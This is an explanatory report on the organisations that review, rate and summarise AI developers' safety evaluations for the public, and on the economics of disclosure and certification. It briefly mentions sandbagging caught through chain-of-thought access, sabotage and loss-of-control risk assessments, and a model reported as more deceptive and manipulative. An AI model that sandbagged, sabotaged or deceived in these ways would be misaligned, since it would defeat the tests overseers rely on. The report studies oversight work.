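# Independent intermediaries between AI companies' internal safety evaluations and the public

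## What companies know, what they publish, and who stands in between

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, test them for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. They hold most of the evidence about how risky their systems are, and they keep much of it confidential. In November 2026, Scripps News noted in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about the technology and its risks had come mainly from the companies themselves.

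Over the past few years, a number of organizations outside the AI developers have begun to collect or examine safety evidence and report on it to the public. This report calls them intermediaries. Some compare what developers publish. Others sign confidentiality agreements, read material that outsiders otherwise never see, and report what it implies about risk. Whether the public becomes better informed depends a good deal on what an intermediary can read and how much of that it may publish.

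### From a test to a system card

An internal evaluation is a developer's own test of what its model can do, how it behaves, or how well the safeguards around it work. Government testers use much the same techniques, and *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the main ones. The cheapest is a set of questions that a second model can mark against a rubric written by experts. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a practice computer system. In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of the model by hand. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. UK AISI warns against making strong claims based on the automated tests alone, because they don't mirror how people really use a model.

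Developers usually test in two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers. Staff first check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, for instance by giving substantial help with developing biological weapons. If it has, they add safeguards, test those, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

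OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company took one safety evaluation, of its gpt-oss model, from testing to publication. Anyone can download gpt-oss and train it further, and the worry was that a malicious actor would train it to the level of biological or cyber capability that OpenAI labels "High". OpenAI's staff therefore tried to train a worst-case version first and evaluated the result. Over several weeks, they shared details of the method and the rollouts (records of the model's test runs) with outside assessors and collected recommendations, some of which changed the final procedure. OpenAI then published a paper and a system card, the document that a developer issues with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In them, it listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the rest.

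This is OpenAI's own account of its process. Readers of the card get a summary rather than the rollouts the assessors read. The assessors checked the reasoning about results that only OpenAI had produced. They did not repeat the training themselves, since few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure for it.

Raw transcripts matter because a score alone may not show how the model arrived at it. Some outside testers of GPT-5 could read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI says this let them identify sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) that might not otherwise show up.

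A company also publishes a system card when it releases a model, so the public learns little from it about models that the company so far uses only in-house. In early 2026, four developers gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a US nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI) access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. A card written for a launch also cannot cover what a model does wrong afterwards, and the company usually holds the logs that would explain it. In July 2026, METR published an outline of the questions that an outside investigation of such behaviour should answer and the access it might need.

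### Why companies keep evidence back

Protecting trade secrets is a major reason companies don't publish more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it counted five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. Anthropic had labelled four of these redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR thought the labels were appropriate on the whole, though one of the passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

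Sharing information with assessors also creates security risks. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has the model itself, and a detailed description of a safeguard may help a reader get round it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to give assessors only the information they need and to check that they can protect it. METR, one such assessor, disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

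Some evidence from safety evaluations would itself help someone do harm. For example, to judge how much a model could help someone trying to make a bioweapon, OpenAI had experts work through biological scenarios with a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful. Transcripts of successful sessions should not be made public.

Few people would dispute that last reason. The commercial one is harder to accept, because the same fact can be both a business secret and a measure of danger. For example, knowing how much AI speeds up a developer's own research would help a competitor, but it would also help others judge how quickly the risks are growing. A person familiar with discussions between evaluators and developers told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

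### Five kinds of intermediary

Aggregators combine evidence about several developers into one rating, comparison or assessment. They see the least internal information of the intermediaries because they work mainly from public documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, ranks companies from several countries. Its reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it engaged with external testers.

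A reviewer reads a developer's risk report, which is its written argument about how much risk its models pose, and judges whether the argument is sound. Reviewers vary in what other material they see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an earlier risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

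Other assessors write their own judgement of the risk, using non-public information that a developer shares under a duty of confidence, public information, and their own tests. METR did this in its work with the four companies. Embedded evaluators do such work inside a developer, with access close to that of an employee. NDTV reported in October 2026 that six METR staff work this way at Anthropic, with company hardware and office space.

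Government institutes also test models, sometimes before release, but they primarily serve the state. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Such an institute can draw on national security expertise that a nonprofit would struggle to obtain, but this may also make some of its findings unsuitable for publication.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. METR has reviewed risk reports, written its own assessment and placed staff inside a developer, so "METR's view" can be hard to interpret when people cite it without saying how much METR had seen.

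### Making facts and weighing them

Intermediaries differ in the work they do as well as in their access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that does some of this work itself, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Generating facts includes measuring whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, or trying to break into a developer's systems. Analysing evidence means reading the accumulated results and judging what they imply about overall risk. Shlegeris finds it odd that widely cited papers on AI auditing don't separate the two, since the skills seem so different. He also suspects that third parties should generate only a small part of the relevant facts in the period when the danger is greatest. The people assessing overall risk would then be several steps removed from the people who ran a given test, as the outside reviewers of gpt-oss were.

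He calls the practice of turning private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering", though he means no insult and expects to find a better word. His test is whether a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out. An assessor who publishes a measurement passes, even if readers cannot check it, but one who writes that things look all right based on private facts fails. The missing facts may be the company's or the assessor's own. UK AISI, for instance, wants to give developers enough information to trust its results without revealing its full testing methodology.

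Shlegeris raises some further choices that any intermediary has to make, and none of them comes free:

- **Reviewer or producer.** An intermediary can respond to a developer's assessment or write one from scratch.
- **Current risk or preparedness.** Present-day risks may look minor until shortly before they become severe. Asking whether a developer is on track to handle later ones means relying on contentious assumptions about the future.
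- **Comparability.** Rankings put pressure on companies to behave better, but they also make it costlier for a company to hand over secrets. METR deliberately made its four-company report very hard to use for comparisons, whereas the Future of Life Institute's index invites them.
- **Missing information.** An intermediary that fills gaps with its best guess rewards a poor performer for hiding. One that marks silence as failure can lose credibility. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers from public evidence, at first scored Google badly on security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

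The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, lists three functions for outsiders. "Confirmation" means checking how a developer ran its evaluations and whether the conclusions follow, by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods or tracing the argument from data to decision. "Robustness" means testing the same safety claims with different methods, including attempts to defeat the safeguards. "Supplementation" means giving a developer expertise or extra staff, such as biosecurity specialists who design tests for internal use.

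The Forum's three functions for outside assessment do not include informing the public. The Forum expects assessment to build confidence among stakeholders, but an assessor could perform all three functions and publish nothing. UK AISI describes broader benefits, including public confidence and government preparedness, but it considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

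### From the 2023 pilots to 2026

In the first half of 2023, the team that later became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. OpenAI described the limits of the GPT-4 tests in its system card. The testers had several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task), and they never had the version that OpenAI launched. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both differences were relevant to the abilities being tested. OpenAI wrote that judging those abilities reliably would require more experiments.

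Many people took METR for an auditor, and in 2024 it issued a correction saying that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform a release decision, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

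Critics complained that same year that developers were barely using outside evaluators. METR seemed to have had no special access since the 2023 tests, and the only recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release appeared to be Google DeepMind's limited arrangement with the UK institute. Companies did invite outside red-teamers, but a specialist who probes a model for ten hours or so does different work from a team that has spent thousands of hours building a suite of tests. People disagreed about who was responsible. One view from inside Anthropic was that no third party could yet perform a strong audit, while people at METR thought the companies' reluctance to share was the bigger obstacle.

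Access has widened a great deal since. In 2025, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of GPT-5, some with fewer safeguards, though it still reviewed and approved what assessors published. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that METR would begin regularly assessing whether the industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. The four-company report followed within months, under agreements that gave the companies no right to approve the final text.

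Discussion of outside verification may still be ahead of the practice. In September 2026, much of the industry was discussing how outsiders might audit safety policies or verify a promise to slow down. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) objected in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify. She also pointed out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

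More access has not always meant more published evidence. In the autumn of 2026, METR analysed internal Anthropic data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction summary, a public statement of whether redactions removed anything the conclusions depend on. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them.

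## What a reader can learn from a summary of hidden evidence

Anyone reading a heavily redacted report, such as METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, has to decide how far to rely on the assessor's word, and what to think of companies that no assessor has published anything about. Economists have studied both problems for decades, usually by looking at sellers who know more about their products than buyers do.

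### Why silence ought to be bad news

Suppose every seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it for free, and buyers know this. The seller with the best product publishes its proof so that buyers don't confuse it with the others. Buyers then lower their opinion of the sellers who stayed silent, since the best product is no longer among theirs. Now the second-best seller gains by publishing, then the third, and so on until only the worst seller has no reason to publish. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic result in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) points out that if unraveling always happened, nobody would need laws that force sellers to disclose.

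In these models, a seller can hide evidence but not fake it. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives an auditor or certifier as one example of what keeps disclosures truthful. So even if every company published its evidence, somebody would still have to check that it was genuine.

Buyers also have to know that the evidence exists. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He argued that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so a manager can withhold bad news without revealing that it exists.

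Suppose 100 companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 50 of them, a representative sample, have tested themselves. The public knows that half have tested but not which half. The untested companies average 50, so a tested company with a score of 30 does better to stay quiet and let people assume it is untested. In equilibrium, tested companies publish only scores above about 41, and about 21 of the 50 stay quiet. Those 21 and the 50 untested companies together average about 41, which is the score the public should assume for any silent company. If 90 of the 100 had tested, the cut-off would drop to about 24. It would reach zero only if all 100 had tested and everyone knew it.

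Sellers in real markets often withhold information even when disclosing it is cheap. Before a US law required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings withheld the fat content, according to a study that Dranove and Jin review. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once the makers had to disclose it, which suggests that shoppers had not already taken silence as a sign of high fat.

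### How much of this applies to AI developers

Part of the theory applies to AI companies. The large developers publish safety policies and system cards, so an informed reader knows that they test for certain dangers before a launch. If a company reported a test for its last model but omits it for the next one, the reader can reasonably count the omission against the company.

Readers may not know to ask about a model that a company uses only in-house. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During those weeks, the public had no reason to infer anything from Anthropic's silence.

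Assessors' own secrecy adds to the problem. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with on a non-public model, and they discuss the model by codename. This is sensible security, but it also means that outsiders can't tell whether METR has examined a developer's unreleased model, which meets Dye's condition for silence to hide bad results.

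Grossman and Milgrom also assume that sellers know the quality of their own products, but AI developers often don't know how dangerous theirs are. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites an independent analyst who studied the biological risk tests that OpenAI published for its o1-preview model and could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Publishing everything would not have answered the question, because nobody had yet produced the evidence needed to answer it.

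AI developers also have multiple audiences with different ideas of quality. Proof that a model is good at finding software vulnerabilities may please investors but alarm regulators. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that a firm that can't predict what its audience wants may prefer to disclose nothing.

Perhaps the biggest gap is that the theory assumes buyers punish silence by paying less. Most of the people a catastrophic failure would hurt are not customers choosing between two chatbots, and many customers will care more about what a model can do for them than about a remote danger to everyone. Even a relatively safe developer may have reason to keep quiet. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers. None of them wanted to publicize the long-term harm of smoking, even those whose cigarettes were less harmful, because the evidence would have hurt sales across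 the industry.

### Why a certifier may reveal very little

If companies won't publish, an outside certifier could examine them all and publish for them, but the certifier would then choose how much to reveal. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that, in a class of markets, a certifier without competitors does best for itself by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard. Once buyers expect decent products to carry the certificate, they assume a product without one is very bad, so sellers will pay a lot to be certified. The certifier can collect much of the value of the trade while telling buyers very little. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

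Coarse certificates are common. *Coarse Grades* observes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory usually treat the exact test results as confidential.

The assumption about fees fits AI assessment badly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, so it has no fee to maximize, although companies have provided access and tokens (the units used to meter model use). But few groups have the access to do this work, and they depend on developers for it. An assessor might settle for a vague verdict to keep that access, which would leave the public about as poorly informed as a profit-seeking certifier would.

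However, a vague verdict can reduce the pressure on whoever issues it. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes in its summary of the research that producers have no reason to bribe a certifier who reveals nothing. The same logic applies to milder pressure, since a developer has less reason to fight over a report that won't change its ranking, such as METR's on the four companies.

### What a verdict is worth: an invented example

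In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 developers (20%) are high-risk and the other 800 are low-risk. An assessor examines them all and correctly classifies 80% of each group.

Among the 200 high-risk developers, the assessor rates 160 "high" and mistakenly rates 40 "low". Among the 800 low-risk developers, it rates 640 "low" and mistakenly rates 160 "high". Of the 680 "low" verdicts, 40 are wrong, or 5.9%. A reader who trusts the assessor should therefore lower the estimated chance that a developer is high-risk from 20% to about 6% after seeing a "low" verdict. A "high" verdict raises that chance to 50%, since 160 of the 320 "high" verdicts are correct. Half are wrong because low-risk developers are four times as common as high-risk ones, so a developer rated "high" may have honest grounds to dispute the verdict.

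Readers who begin with different estimates of the risk will still disagree after reading the summary. Someone who put the chance of high risk at 50% beforehand would still put it at 20% after a "low" verdict. To agree, readers would need to see evidence they could weigh themselves.

Suppose that pressure from developers turns 30% of the "high" findings into "low" ones. The pressure can be subtle. Dranove and Jin mention smog-check inspectors who may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes brings in business. Of the 320 "high" findings, 96 change, including 48 for developers whose risk really is high. There are now 680 + 96 = 776 "low" verdicts, and 40 + 48 = 88 of them are wrong. The chance of high risk after a "low" verdict is therefore 88 ÷ 776, or 11.3%, almost twice what it was. The verdict looks the same, so a reader who doesn't know about the pressure will still believe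 the chance is 5.9%.

Developers can also influence the public picture by leaving. Go back to the honest assessor, and let it examine only 500 of the 1,000 developers, with the same mix of risks. It drafts 340 "low" verdicts and 160 "high" ones. Half of the developers with a "high" draft then leave before publication, and nobody tells the public that they took part. (METR offered companies a silent exit in its four-company assessment.)

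| What the public sees | Developers | Of these, high-risk | Share high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" verdict | 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| "High" verdict | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Silence: never assessed | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Silence: left the assessment | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| All silent developers together | 580 | 140 | 24.1% |

An outsider can't tell the developers that left from the 500 that the assessor never saw, so silence raises the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 24%. Of the 420 published verdicts, 340 (81%) were "low". If no developers had left, the share would have been 340 of 500 verdicts, or 68%.

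The departures distort conclusions about the industry, though each "low" verdict is as reliable as it was before. Only 60 of the 420 developers with a published verdict (about 14%) are high-risk, so anyone who treats those 420 as a fair sample will think the industry is safer than it is.

The example assumes that developers who volunteer are no safer than the rest, which may make the silent ones look safer than they are. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that companies may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good findings. If so, the developers that nobody has assessed are riskier than average, and readers have more reason to worry about silence than the 24% implies.

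Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings but still require public disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. In the example, readers could then identify the 80 developers that left and put their chance of high risk at 50%, just as if they had seen the "high" verdict, so a developer would gain nothing by leaving. In practice, some would also leave for innocent reasons, such as protecting a trade secret. If one in ten developers with a "low" draft left too, 114 developers would leave, 42 of them high-risk, and the chance of high risk would be 37%. Readers would still learn much more than they would from a silent exit.

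*Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks* (2025), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion about records of who holds evidence. It models evidence that passes through intermediaries to a decision-maker. If a public log shows who holds the file and when each review is due, the decision-maker can infer something from the holder's failure to release it. After enough delay, the holder has too much to lose by skipping another review. A fixed timetable for AI assessments could work the same way. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, and readers would notice if one were missing.

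### Publishing the evidence itself

An assessor can say nothing publicly, announce only that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the reasoning and evidence. Charnock and colleagues worry that a bare announcement could create a false sense of security if people mistook participation for a good result. In the example above, a reader who learns that a developer was assessed, but not what the verdict was, should still put the probability at 20%. A detailed report lets readers separate well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, but it takes longer to clear for publication and risks exposing more sensitive information.

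The main advantage of publishing the evidence, rather than relying on an intermediary, is that many people can look for mistakes. Suppose a second assessor, also right 80% of the time, examines the evidence afresh and makes errors unrelated to those of the first. Of the 520 developers that both assessors rate "low", 8 are high-risk, or 1.5%. A second assessor who had read only the first one's summary could add very little.

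Published measurements can also change what companies do. Dranove and Jin describe a study of Los Angeles County, which began posting hygiene grades in restaurants in 1998. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, largely because restaurants and people cooking at home improved their hygiene. Larger water suppliers in Massachusetts cut their total violations by 30–44% after they had to mail reports on contaminants to customers. A hygiene grade is far easier to act on than an argument about whether an AI system might sabotage its developer's research.

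Full disclosure can cause problems besides revealing secrets. A company that must publish every finding may look for fewer, as a drug company might limit its studies of side effects. It may also focus on whatever the public can see. A US scheme collected many measures of nursing home quality but published only some of them, and one study that Dranove and Jin cite found that the published measures barely improved while the unpublished ones got worse. If AI developers published a fixed list of test results, they would have a similar reason to neglect dangers the list didn't cover.

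Few people in this debate ask companies to disclose everything. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a METR post from January 2025, called for more transparency about non-public models but accepted that companies need not share everything about them, since transparency sometimes conflicts with security. That June, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which it describes as its current views on the information relevant to making these risks visible. Transformer reports that experts disagree about what meaningful transparency requires. One recurring demand is that companies share enough concrete detail, including benchmark results, forecasts and red-teaming results, for outside experts to evaluate their safety claims.

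The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had just spent months on a public assessment of loss-of-control risk, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. Under a norm of openness, the company would have to justify each thing it withheld. Framing the choice this way seems more useful than treating it as one between publishing everything and publishing nothing, because an intermediary could operate under either rule, and its readers would learn much more under the second.

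### Telling a government, or blowing the whistle

Confidential reporting to a government gives the evidence to people who may have the power to act on it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary sharing, in which a developer might brief an agency about a new capability or early red-teaming results, on terms that suit both sides. Maheshwari and colleagues discuss reporting on internal models in connection with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act.

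A government can receive details that would be too dangerous to publish. The public, though, still has only a summary of hidden evidence at best, and now has to trust an agency as well as a company. If the agency publishes nothing, people may take its silence as reassurance. *No news is good news* models this inference for companies that face lawsuits for hiding bad results. When investors expect companies to disclose bad news, they reward silence, but a company with something to hide can stay silent too. A reporting duty for AI incidents would have the same weakness unless somebody could detect the incidents developers didn't report.

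Public assessment and government reporting can also be combined. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators regularly publish their findings, and take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body when other mechanisms have failed.

Whistleblowers don't need the company to give them access or approve what they say, so they can reveal what both the developer and its chosen assessor would have left out. But their disclosures are a poor substitute for regular reporting, because they depend on one person having seen the problem and being willing to take a serious personal risk, and outsiders may struggle to check a partial account. The public can infer little from the absence of a whistleblower, since employees may be afraid to speak or may never have seen the relevant evidence.

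An evaluator inside the company could give worried employees a less drastic way to raise concerns. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management, and list this as a difficulty for companies trying to control information. But the evaluators' presence could also lead staff to censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see.

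Evaluators may have to become whistleblowers themselves. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the agreement between developer and evaluator could preserve any whistleblowing rights that apply, so that evaluators can still make protected disclosures if the agreed route for raising concerns is missing or doesn't work. Developers may want notice of such disclosures and a chance to review them first, but too much notice or review would delay a warning or discourage the evaluator from giving it.

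### Do intermediaries help companies publish less?

A sceptic could say that independent assessment reduces the pressure on developers to publish anything themselves. A developer could show its evidence to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement and then cite the reassuring verdict, leaving the public with one opinion when it might have had the data.

Something similar has happened in American health insurance. In a study that Dranove and Jin describe, only about half of health maintenance organizations (a type of insurer) voluntarily disclosed their quality through the National Committee on Quality Assurance, which collects and publishes such figures. Some of the others had already reported their figures to the committee but told it to withhold them, so cost wasn't the main reason for not disclosing, and the intermediary had evidence that the public didn't see. The insurers that allowed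 publication had better quality on average, but the two groups overlapped in quality, so customers couldn't safely assume that an insurer that didn't disclose was a bad one.

A seal of approval can mislead people if the certifier checks little before awarding it. Dranove and Jin also cite a study of TRUSTe, which certified websites as trustworthy. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, which the study attributed to a lack of substantial verification.

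Defenders of intermediaries can reply that without a summary, readers would usually get nothing. There is little reason to think that the four companies would have published what they told METR about their internal models if METR had never asked. Even an imperfect verdict on such evidence helps readers. In the invented example, a reader who knew that the assessor was under pressure, and allowed for it, could still lower the estimated chance of high risk from 20% to 11.3% after a verdict of "low".

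That reply is much weaker for evidence that a company used to publish or could easily publish. A developer that drops a set of results from its system card because "METR has seen them" has made the public worse off, whatever METR concluded. A reader should be able to check fairly easily whether this is happening by comparing what a company publishes about similar models before and after it starts working with an assessor.

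An intermediary can also make it harder for a company to keep quiet. If it lists the kinds of evidence it requested but didn't get, or received but couldn't publish, outsiders know that the evidence exists or that the company refused to provide it. Dye's explanation for why silence succeeds no longer applies, and readers can start to count the gaps against the company. An assessor could also refuse to issue a favourable verdict until the developer had published a minimum amount of its own evidence.

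Assessors may have little power to insist on such terms while developers take part voluntarily. *Coarse Grades* compares two American labels for household appliances. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's exact energy use and likely running cost.

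## Ratings and syntheses built from public documents

An organisation that rates AI developers from public documents doesn't need their agreement, so no company can block the report or withdraw before publication. Readers can also look up most of the evidence themselves. But the rater sees little beyond what the companies choose to publish and what they are willing to disclose in a questionnaire.

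Comparing many system cards can reveal gaps that a reader of one card would miss. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies in its Summer 2026 index had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but reported none for Opus 4.7.

### How the main ratings work

The simplest method is to count disclosures. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have done this since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its model's size and architecture. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

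For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies to submit their own information on the index's indicators. Only 30% of those contacted agreed, down from 74% in 2024. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the information by hand and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. They disclose that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, and say that the scores were final by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

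The average score fell by 17 points from 2024, but this overstates how much more secretive the companies became, because the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy and had added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the average would have been about 50. Some companies' scores still fell sharply, including Meta's (29 points) and Mistral's (37 points).

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, grades the commitments in AI companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for finding and managing severe risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all of SaferAI, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention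 it and 100% if the company has implemented it in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI has updated its ratings since, most recently in July 2026.

The Future of Life Institute relies on a panel of seven outside experts to grade AI companies. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and send each company a questionnaire. Five of the nine companies answered for the Summer 2026 edition: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies replied for the previous edition. The experts then read the evidence in the domains they know and give each company one letter grade per domain, deciding for themselves how much each indicator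 should count. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six results.

On this scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0, Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind 2.01 (C) and Meta 1.32 (D+). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One passage in the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+, but a C+ requires at least 2.3.

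Some syntheses have no scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine possible elements of a safety framework and records which of 12 published frameworks contain each one. All 12 describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities when testing it.

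The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the second edition came out in February 2026. The report does not rate developers, so it can help a reader judge how much a type of test can show, but not whether a particular company ran the test well.

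### From a system card to a grade

The institute's index has six indicators in its Risk Assessment domain, including "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing". This indicator covers whether outsiders could test a model before release, what access they had and how independent they were. For this edition, the institute revised its questionnaire to ask about each tester's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company.

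Staff at the institute combined Anthropic's answers with the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. They recorded one outside tester, UK AISI, which examined a pre-release version for cyber capabilities and an unreleased version for signs of misalignment. It could read the model's full chain of thought during the misalignment tests. UK AISI could publish its findings after Anthropic had reviewed and possibly redacted them. Staff entered "not specified" for UK AISI's financial independence from Anthropic and for when the tests took place.

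The much longer entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 names Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as testers. OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks, and that the highest level of access was to a version without the usual safety training or filters. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from the pre-release period. According to the entry, the external tests finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company.

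The reviewers read these entries alongside the evidence for the domain's other five indicators. In their grading guide, a C means "partial assessments" with "little external input", and a B means robust assessments with "limited external review". Both companies received a C+ for the whole domain. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research autonomously.

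Readers can check each step from the system card to the evidence sheet, but they can't see how the reviewers turned the sheet into a grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and does not grade indicators separately, so readers can't tell how much, if at all, OpenAI's longer list of testers helped its grade.

### Safety, or willingness to disclose?

The transparency index is designed to measure disclosure, so its scores shouldn't be read as safety scores. The Future of Life Institute tries to measure safety practices, but it admits it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about them. It also can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Its index leaves out how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this, though few safeguards matter more. In *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026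 AI Safety Index* (2026), eWeek cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

A blank entry can also reflect how the institute defined an indicator. The institute's evidence sheet has "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies under independent review of safety evaluations. Yet METR had published reviews of two Anthropic risk reports in March and May 2026, before the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. The entry was tied to Opus 4.7, while the March review was about Opus 4.6 and the May review was about a risk report from February. METR's reviews weren't full audits, so the reviewer who complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit" may have been right. But in the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute lists the promise of external reviews of risk reports among the strengths of Anthropic's policy.

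Ratings based on public documents can penalise companies for being candid. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use, and the institute criticised this timing and recommended that OpenAI assess internal risks earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the timing and received no such recommendation. The institute also called OpenAI the only company to disclose how external testing related to internal deployment, although the institute's own evidence sheet lists Meta's external tests as coming before broad internal use. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether the disclosure lowered OpenAI's grade. Reviewers could avoid penalising honesty by treating "not specified" as at least as bad as "after internal deployment".

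Among the lowest-rated companies, reporting unfavorable results earned a better grade than reporting almost nothing. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, and its tests had large gaps, including nothing on AI research. It still received a D- for risk assessment, while the four companies that gave reviewers almost nothing to assess each received an F. Reviewers also credited Alibaba Cloud for being open about its model's misaligned tendencies.

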